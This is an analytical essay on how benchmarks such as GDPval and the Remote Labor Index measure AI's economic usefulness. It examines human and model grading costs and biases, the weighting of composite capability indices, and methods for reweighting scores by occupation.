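The GDPval and Remote Labor Index teams both filtered out work their graders couldn't judge. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues started with Upwork's 64 categories and dropped 21 before collecting any projects. They excluded search-engine optimisation, for instance, because it takes time to see whether a website climbs the rankings. They also left out work that evaluators couldn't open in a web-based viewer, which is why the index leans heavily towards things people can see or hear.

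That rule excluded back-end development, the programming behind a website that visitors never see. Unit tests can often check such code easily, but a person can't check it by looking at a screen. So human grading also selects for tasks that are easy for people to grade, and in this case it removed work that automatic grading favours.

The RLI also excludes content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. This makes it a better test of future progress, but it means the 15.8% automation rate probably underestimates how much freelance work AI could handle, at least among projects that one person can finish alone.

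OpenAI excluded tasks from GDPval if they depend on communication between people, extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or personal information. GDPval can therefore include producing an estate agent's brochure, but not negotiating the price. Similarly, an RLI project may involve designing a building, but not managing the team that builds it. Neither benchmark includes work that requires living with a decision for a year or noticing months later that a plan was wrong.

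The written request also spares the model from having to find out what the work is. Graders rated 89% of GDPval's tasks as well specified. In one experiment, OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out hints such as where to find data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment covers only one model, so it can't show whether models are improving at this more slowly than at other skills.

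Brand and Burnham conclude that very high scores would mean professionals delegate more tasks to AI, much as programmers already do, but wouldn't show that AI can take over whole jobs. That seems right for both benchmarks. An index of paid work would need other evidence about coordination and long-term responsibility, or would have to state that it leaves them out.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that it is a mistake to build a general benchmark from shares of GDP or O*NET's list of occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields, such as chip design and finance, and deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. Their sample may be better than GDPval's for forecasting AI companies' revenue, though GDPval addresses a different question.

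### What human grading costs

Reviewing professional work is expensive because the reviewer has to understand the task first. OpenAI's graders took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task the first time they saw it. This cost $86, about a quarter of the $361 it cost for a professional to do the task.

OpenAI's main results also took far more grading than the minimum of 220 hours per model. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At over an hour each, these comparisons take about a year of full-time work.

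Most of the extra grading adds little to a trend estimate. Suppose a model wins half its comparisons, with no ties, and graders agree 71% of the time. With one comparison per task, its score has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. With nine, the error falls to about 2.3 points, or somewhat lower if the model's attempts at the same task vary in quality. Graders could instead spend the same hours grading nine models once per task. Nine slightly noisier scores are much more useful for estimating a slope than one precise score.

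The RLI takes less time to grade. Each evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, so three evaluations for each of 240 projects take about 140 hours per agent. Evaluations are quick partly because evaluators can stop as soon as they find a fatal flaw. As agents improve, evaluators will have to look harder, and Mazeika and colleagues expect each evaluation to take longer.

Running the agents has also become a large expense, so the RLI would not be cheap even if grading were free. At $100 an hour, 140 hours of evaluation would cost $14,000, while the budget for running Fable 5 allowed up to $36,000 across all the projects.

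These costs explain why few models have scores. OpenAI's paper compares seven models and the first RLI paper compares six agents, so both benchmarks add few scores to a stitched index, mostly for models that were leading at the time of testing. The shortage matters less for estimating a trend in the best models, which takes fewer scores than ranking every model.

### Replacing the experts with models

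OpenAI's automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with experts nearly as often as experts agreed with each other. It did worse when grading work by capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models rate their own answers more highly. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that required finding music online. OpenAI still recommends using human experts to grade the tasks.

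Artificial Analysis uses a different procedure for GDPval-AA, its version of the benchmark. It runs every model in the same software, has a model judge compare two AI submissions for the same task, and calculates Elo ratings from the results. Each comparison goes to one of three judges, currently models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which should reduce the advantage a model gets when the judge is from its own family.

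Artificial Analysis adjusts the ratings for differences in the judges' reliability, but it estimates that reliability from the panel's past judgements. If all three judges were impressed by the same polished layout and missed the same wrong figure, the method would treat their shared mistake as accuracy. The comparisons also leave out the professional's work, so they can show that one model beats another but not how often either would satisfy an employer.

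Errors of this kind matter most for trends if they grow as models improve. The Center for AI Safety found exactly that when it built a model judge for the RLI. It adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate matched the human one on earlier models, then applied it to newer ones:

| Models | Human evaluators | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, used to adjust the judge | 3.3% | about 3% |
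| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so anyone comparing two models might not notice a problem. But its scores would make a trend look much too steep. From the earlier models to Opus 4.8, the human score rose by 5 percentage points and the judge's score rose by nearly 16. Even in log-odds, the judge's rise was about twice as large.

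Newer agents may produce more work that only looks right at first sight, and a weak judge passes it. In a bathroom design project, for example, the client wanted a realistic picture of a 3D model. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture from an image generator, along with a crude model that didn't match it. A judge has to open the 3D file to see the mismatch, and current models are bad at operating such software.

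The RLI judge's error grew from almost nothing to 10 points or more, whereas the gap in METR's study with maintainers mostly affected the level of the trend. An automated grader that is accurate on last year's models therefore needs to be checked against humans again for each new generation.

Evaluators could make that check without having people grade every project. The judge passed about 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, and humans accepted 15. If the judge rarely fails good work, people could review only the 43 and a random sample of the rest, which would cut their grading by more than half. The Center for AI Safety hasn't published how often the judge rejected work that humans accepted, so it's unclear how large the sample would need to be.

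### Weights in composite indices

Neither benchmark is in the current Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. GDPval-AA joined it in January 2026 and had a weight of 10% that September, but Artificial Analysis removed it in October. The RLI doesn't appear in the index's published version history. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, is a weighted average of nine evaluations:

| What decides the score | Evaluations and weights | Total |
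|---|---|---|
| Tests or another program | Terminal-Bench-Science (15%), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%), CritPt v2 (10%), AutomationBench-AA (5%) | 40% |
| Answer key, with a model matching answers to it | AA-Omniscience (15%), HLE-Diamond (10%) | 25% |
| Model judge, alone or with tests | AA-Briefcase (15%), FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), GDP.pdf (5%) | 35% |
| Human graders | None | 0% |

AA-Briefcase now covers much of what GDPval-AA did. Its 91 tasks come from simulated business projects that last several weeks and include thousands of source files, but models do each task separately. Model judges check the work against a rubric and compare the analysis and presentation of different submissions. Artificial Analysis converts the Elo rating into a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A gain of 400 Elo points, which means winning about ten comparisons for every one lost, raises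 that score by 0.2 and the whole index by 3 points out of 100.

About a third of the index thus depends on model judges. If they overrated a new model by 10 percentage points on all three evaluations, which is roughly the error on Opus 4.8 in the RLI, the index would be 3.5 points too high. Nobody has shown that they do, and a judge checking facts against a rubric should be more accurate than one inspecting a 3D model. But the index has no human-graded component that would reveal such an error.

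Because the index's contents change between versions, a chart of progress also has to use one version throughout. The version that added GDPval-AA, for example, dropped three checkable tests (MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025).

Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives AA-Briefcase 30% of the weight in the finance and accounting index. In a Japanese version of the page, which appears to be older, AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA together make up that 30%.

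The Epoch Capabilities Index includes both GDPval and the RLI, with no fixed weight for either. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, Epoch takes the results from the developers' public leaderboards. The published results include both models tested in the original setup and models that had 24 hours and a critic. Unless Epoch corrects for this difference, its index will count part of the gain from the better setup as an improvement in the models.

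## Reweighting an index by occupation

Epoch's index already draws on years of scores, while benchmarks built from paid work have scores for only a few recent models. One proposal is to keep the existing scores and change how much each counts. If 45% of benchmark examples concern computing but only about 3% of workers have computing jobs, each computing task can count for less and each management task for more. Pollsters do the same when too many survey respondents are old.

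### Earlier links between benchmarks and jobs

Researchers linked AI progress to occupations well before composite capability indices existed. In 2018, Felten, Raj and Seamans made the link using the 52 abilities in O*NET, such as oral comprehension and manual dexterity. They measured how fast AI had improved in areas such as image recognition, estimated which abilities each area relates to, and combined the results, weighting each ability by how much an occupation relies on it. In 2021, Tolan and colleagues connected 328 AI benchmarks to 59 kinds of work task through 14 cognitive abilities. They measured how much research each benchmark attracted, not how fast its scores rose. This avoids comparing scores across benchmarks, but it makes the result depend even more directly on what researchers choose to benchmark.

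*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) uses a similar method. It estimates AI's level in each ability from company reports and benchmarks such as MMLU, HumanEval and SWE-bench, then averages the estimates, weighting each ability by its importance to the occupation. It then raises the scores of tasks that closely match AI benchmarks, such as data entry, and lowers those of physical or interpersonal tasks. This adjustment may accurately reflect what AI can do today, but it also builds the selection for easily graded tasks into the occupation scores, because tasks score higher for resembling ones that people have benchmarked.

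These methods produce a score for each occupation, and combining the scores into a single number for AI requires deciding how much each occupation counts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which measures the economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, gives each of nine sectors its share of GDP and divides that share among the sector's occupations in proportion to employment. It already values each task at the expert's time multiplied by the occupation's median wage, so it leaves wages out of the weights to avoid counting them twice.

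*The Iceberg Index* (2025) weights by wages and employment, and adds up the wage value of the skills AI can perform. However, it counts a skill as automatable if software tools exist that a language model can use for it, which is weak evidence of how well the model does the work.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves the choice of weights to its users and doesn't work out a set for the labour market.

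### Weights from employment and pay

Post-stratification is the standard way to calculate such weights. An analyst sorts the tasks into groups and gives every task in group g the weight

w_g = (g's share of the population) / (g's share of the sample)

A group that is twice as common in the sample as in the population gets a weight of 0.5, so it ends up with its correct share.

The sample shares come from the mapping by Wang and colleagues. The figure for computing is taken from the counts in the study's summary, *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*. The population shares below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which reports 155.5 million US jobs in May 2025, with average pay of $69,770. A group's share of pay is its number of jobs times its average pay, divided by the same product for all jobs.

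| Group | Share of benchmark examples | Share of jobs | Weight by jobs | Share of pay | Weight by pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 45.0% | 3.4% | 0.08 | 5.8% | 0.13 |
| Management | 1.4% | 7.2% | 5.1 | 14.9% | 10.6 |
| Legal | 0.3% | 0.8% | 2.8 | 1.7% | 5.6 |
| All other work | 53.3% | 88.6% | 1.7 | 77.6% | 1.5 |

One management task counts as much as 68 computing tasks if the index represents jobs, and as much as 82 if it represents pay.

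If scores rise by 12 points a year on computing tasks, 2 on management tasks and 6 on all other tasks, the unweighted index rises by 8.6 points a year. Weighting by jobs cuts this to 5.9, and weighting by pay cuts it to 5.8. The two weighted figures are close because the other tasks carry most of the weight in both. The gap widens if management scores rise as fast as computing scores, to 6.6 points a year weighted by jobs and 7.2 weighted by pay.

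The weights depend on the accuracy of the shares used to calculate them. If the summary's count for management is right and the paper's 1.4% is wrong, management's weight by jobs falls from 5.1 to 2.0. The figure for computing is more reliable. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) reports slightly different figures from the same study, with mathematics and coding at 39.7% of benchmarking effort and 3.5% of jobs, which gives a weight of 0.09. Most tasks also belong to more than one job family, but post-stratification needs each task's shares to add up to one. An analyst could count a task labelled both legal and computing as half of each, but this would change the sample shares in the table.

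Official statistics also don't settle which population to use. The Bureau's survey leaves out self-employed people and partners in unincorporated firms, so it misses many lawyers. Its pay figures exclude overtime and some bonuses. For an index of AI's usefulness in AI research, both sets of weights would be badly wrong because they would give almost no weight to the most relevant tasks.

### How much precision the weights cost

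Large weights make an average depend on a few tasks. The effective sample size measures this loss:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted tasks that would give an average as precise as the weighted one, assuming the scores are independent and vary by similar amounts.

A sample of 1,000 examples in the table's proportions has 450 in computing, 14 in management, 3 in law and 533 in other work. When the examples are weighted by jobs, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 1,864, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,864, or 536. When they are weighted by pay, it is only 355. Most of the additional loss comes from the 14 management examples, which now determine 15% of the index. If a model passes one more of them, the index rises by about a point, compared with 0.013 points for one more computing example.

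Each of the three legal examples has a large weight too, but together they determine less than 2% of the index. Legal examples would count for much more in an index of professional work that covered only computing, management and law. In that index, 1,000 examples would include about 964 computing tasks, 30 management tasks and six legal ones. Weighting by jobs would give each legal task a weight of 11.5, 37 times that of a computing task, and reduce the effective sample size to 71.

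Even these figures overstate the effective sample size. The row for all other work combines about twenty job families, and weighting each separately would reduce the effective sample size further. The full dataset has only about 58 legal examples, which provide less information than 58 independent tasks if they come from two or three benchmarks with similar formats.

### Groups with no tasks

Post-stratification needs at least one task in every group, because the formula divides by each group's share of the sample. The benchmarks that Wang and colleagues mapped have no tasks in ten of the 23 job families, so this requirement fails even at the broadest level. An analyst can merge an empty family with a similar one, which assumes that AI improves equally fast at both, or leave it out and say that the index doesn't cover it.

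Finer groups describe work better but are more often empty. Wan and colleagues searched about 4.5 million public chatbot conversations for examples of O*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities. They found at least 50 suitable queries for only 143 activities, or 6.9%, and estimated that a much more expensive search would raise this to 38.6%.

To fill the gaps, they had a language model play a worker in each occupation and write the queries. This gave them test questions for every activity, but they have published results for only some. They estimate that their queries cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's.

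The cheap queries cover more occupations but probably add little hard-to-grade work. A second model checks that each query contains all the information needed to answer it, which excludes tasks where finding that information is most of the job. Another model grades each answer by comparing it with one from OpenAI's o3-mini. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's tasks are of higher quality and closer to the work people deliver.

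### Tasks missing within a group

Reweighting also assumes that, within each group, AI improves as fast at tasks the benchmarks omit as at tasks they include. If the legal tasks all involve finding citations, giving them more weight treats progress at finding citations as progress at negotiation and advice too.

Weighting an index by jobs can leave most of its error in place. Suppose AI improves by 12 points a year at computing, and computing benchmarks measure this accurately. In every other field, AI improves by 5 points a year across all the work, but benchmarks cover only the checkable part, where it gains 9. The unweighted index rises by 10.4 points a year. Weighting by jobs lowers that to 9.1, but the true job-weighted rate is 5.2. The weights remove only a quarter of the error because they shift emphasis from accurate benchmarks to inaccurate ones.

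Wan and colleagues wrote synthetic queries for 20 activities that were well represented in the chatbot conversations and 20 that weren't, and tested ten models on both sets. The models' rankings on the two sets had an average correlation of 0.86, so a model that does well on activities with plenty of data tends to do well on the others. But the same method produced both sets of queries and a model judge graded both, so the test would miss a lag in work that a judge can't grade. The rankings of ten models are also weak evidence about growth rates.

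The best evidence for the assumption comes from two METR comparisons. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found similar progress on tidier and messier tasks, and in a November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues found similar progress on cheaper and costlier tasks. Both results come mainly from software, but reweighting by jobs cuts computing's share of the index from 45% to 3%. Management and law have no comparable test, so the assumption is least certain for the fields with the largest weights.

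### Weights in a stitched index

The calculations so far apply to a plain average. To reweight a stitched index such as Epoch's, an analyst would multiply each squared error by a weight, for example to make the fit match scores on legal benchmarks more closely. If every skill improves steadily, the weights have no effect, because the steepness values already account for slow progress and leave no errors to reweight. The anchors also do not change.

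Weights matter when benchmarks disagree about a model. In the earlier coding and drafting example, one model's coding score implied a capability of 0 and its drafting score implied a capability of 1. The least-squares estimate was 0.15, but it rises to 0.91 if the drafting score counts 37 times as much and the steepness values stay fixed. Reweighting can therefore change the shape of the trend, including any acceleration, but it can't correct the overall slope.

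There may be too few scores to reweight an index by occupation well. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) fits a similar capability scale to 64 benchmarks, but its dataset has GDPval scores for only eleven models and Remote Labor Index scores for only twelve. Large weights on so few scores would also magnify their errors.

Zhu's results show why an unchanged ranking is not enough to validate a trend. The paper uses the capability scale to estimate how fast AI prices are falling for a given level of quality. Ten benchmarks connect older models with newer ones, and six of these showed signs that models might have seen the questions in training. Leaving out the six hardly changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders. But under two of three ways of handling measurement error, the estimated annual fall in the logarithm of price became smaller by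 0.40 and 0.51, mostly because rising capability explained only about half as much of it. (The third method gave a change of 0.17, which could be zero.)

### Separate trends in hours, acceptance or dollars

An analyst can avoid the anchor problem by measuring each occupation's trend in a unit that doesn't depend on the fit, such as hours of human work, and only then averaging the trends. If the time horizon doubles every four months in computing and every eight in law, the rates are 3 and 1.5 doublings a year. With equal weights, the average is 2.25 doublings a year, or one every 5.3 months.

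The analyst has to average the growth rates rather than the horizons. Suppose both horizons start at one hour, and after two years the computing horizon reaches 64 hours and the other reaches eight. Their ordinary average is 36 hours, and over time it would grow almost as fast as the computing horizon alone, however small computing's weight. Their geometric mean is about 23 hours and keeps growing at the average rate. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) uses a weighted geometric mean for a related reason when scoring how susceptible industries are to AI, so that a high score on one dimension can't fully make up for a low score on another.

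Data on how long people take to do tasks is expensive to collect, and for most occupations nobody has enough of it. In many fields, it is easier to measure the share of AI work that a client or colleague would accept. But each field has its own standard of acceptable work, and the percentage is not very informative when it is close to 0 or 100.

Dollars have the advantage that they can be added across occupations. *Joules-to-GDP* does this by combining expert time with wages, although the result depends on the wage statistic. Using mean instead of median wages raises the measured value per unit of energy even when the AI did the same work. A trend in dollars should also hold wages at one year's level. Otherwise, if AI lowered translators' pay, it would appear to have become worse at translation.

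Separate trends for each occupation still need tasks in every group, but they make gaps in the data much easier to see than a weighted index, which hides them in a single number. On a chart of separate trends, a reader would notice that law has no line, or one based on four models.

### Grouping by ease of grading as well

Analysts can account for missing tasks more directly by dividing each occupation into easy-to-grade and hard-to-grade work. They could roughly estimate each group's share of the occupation's tasks from the ratings that Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink produced for O*NET tasks, once human experts had checked a sample of those ratings.

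Suppose 60% of legal work is hard to grade, but only six of the 58 legal examples are. Each of those six then needs 13 times the weight of an easy one, and the effective sample size falls from 58 to 16. That is a poor sample, but it includes some of the hard-to-grade work. If none of the 58 is hard to grade, weighting is impossible, and reporting that is more accurate than giving a precise legal score based only on citations.

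As model judges improve, more tasks also become easy to grade. If analysts reclassified tasks every year, the easy-to-grade group would gradually take in harder work, and its trend would flatten even if AI kept improving at the same rate. To avoid this, they would have to fix the classification at one date.

### A bound for work that nobody has graded

When a group of tasks has no scores, an analyst can still calculate the range of results that the known data allow. Suppose 40% of legal work is graded, and AI now succeeds on 60% of it. Its success rate on the ungraded work could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so its success rate across all legal work is between 24% and 84%.

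The graded part adds 0.4 × 30 = 12 points to the overall gain over the two years. The rest depends on what one assumes:

| Assumption about the ungraded 60% | Gain across all legal work |
|---|---|
| None | −48 to +72 points |
| AI hasn't become worse at it | +12 to +72 points |
| AI also hasn't gained more than on graded work | +12 to +30 points |
| AI has also gained at least half as much as on graded work | +21 to +30 points |

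Without assumptions, the data can't even show that AI has improved at legal work overall. The second row's assumption is mild, since newer models seldom become much worse at a whole field. The third row's is more doubtful, because once AI has nearly mastered the checkable tasks, it may gain more points on the others, where it has more room to improve.

Post-stratification by occupation would give a gain of 30 points, the top of the last two ranges, because it assumes equal progress on graded and ungraded work. If that assumption is right, the figure is exact, but a reader who sees only the 30 can't tell that a gain of 12 is also consistent with the evidence.

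Uncertainty about law alone hardly affects an index of all jobs. Law's gain could be anywhere from 12 to 30 points, but with law's 0.84% share, that 18-point difference changes the index by only 0.15 points. But if 60% of all work is ungraded and the graded part gains 30 points, the gain for the whole index could also be anywhere from 12 to 30 points. Even rough scores for a large ungraded occupation would narrow that range much more than precise scores for a small one.

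### Scales without equal intervals

Lewis objects to all of these methods because measuring how fast AI is improving requires a scale with equal intervals, on which one more unit always means the same amount of extra capability. Degrees Celsius work this way for temperature, but benchmark scores may not. Going from 40% to 60% on a legal benchmark could take more or less extra ability than going from 60% to 80%, and no set of weights can show which. Averaging several unevenly spaced scales doesn't make the result evenly spaced.

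Using an outside unit such as hours doesn't fully solve the problem, because equal steps in hours aren't necessarily equal steps in capability. Lewis notes that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 at 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress, which is hard to believe.

The objection is sound for claims about capability in general, but many questions don't need such a scale. A law firm may only want to know what share of AI drafts its partners would accept next year, which it can estimate directly from the trend in acceptance. One reader of Lewis's essay makes a similar point about engineering, where people check whether a measurement predicts the outcome they need, and keep checking that it still does. Lewis also thinks money is the least bad unit, because people care about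 economic effects for their own sake.

Rankings also remain valid when a scale is unevenly spaced, as Lewis accepts, and so do some comparisons between groups. If AI's acceptance rate starts at 20% in both law and accounting and reaches 40% in law and 70% in accounting, accounting has gained more under any rescaling that applies to both and keeps scores in order. A constant proportional error doesn't affect doublings per year either. If every human time for legal tasks is three times too long, the error changes the legal horizon but not its growth rate.

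Trends by group could also help test Lewis's explanation for the acceleration of 2024. Many benchmarks released from that year on cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of reasoning models, and they are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Lewis suspects that the new benchmarks tilted the index towards what the new models did best, but calls the evidence far from conclusive, because the benchmarks may have become better at distinguishing between models. Adding coding benchmarks can't raise computing's share of a plain average with fixed occupational weights. If the acceleration still appeared at about the same date in law, management and computing, each measured on an unchanged set of tasks, a changing mix of benchmarks would be a poor explanation for it.
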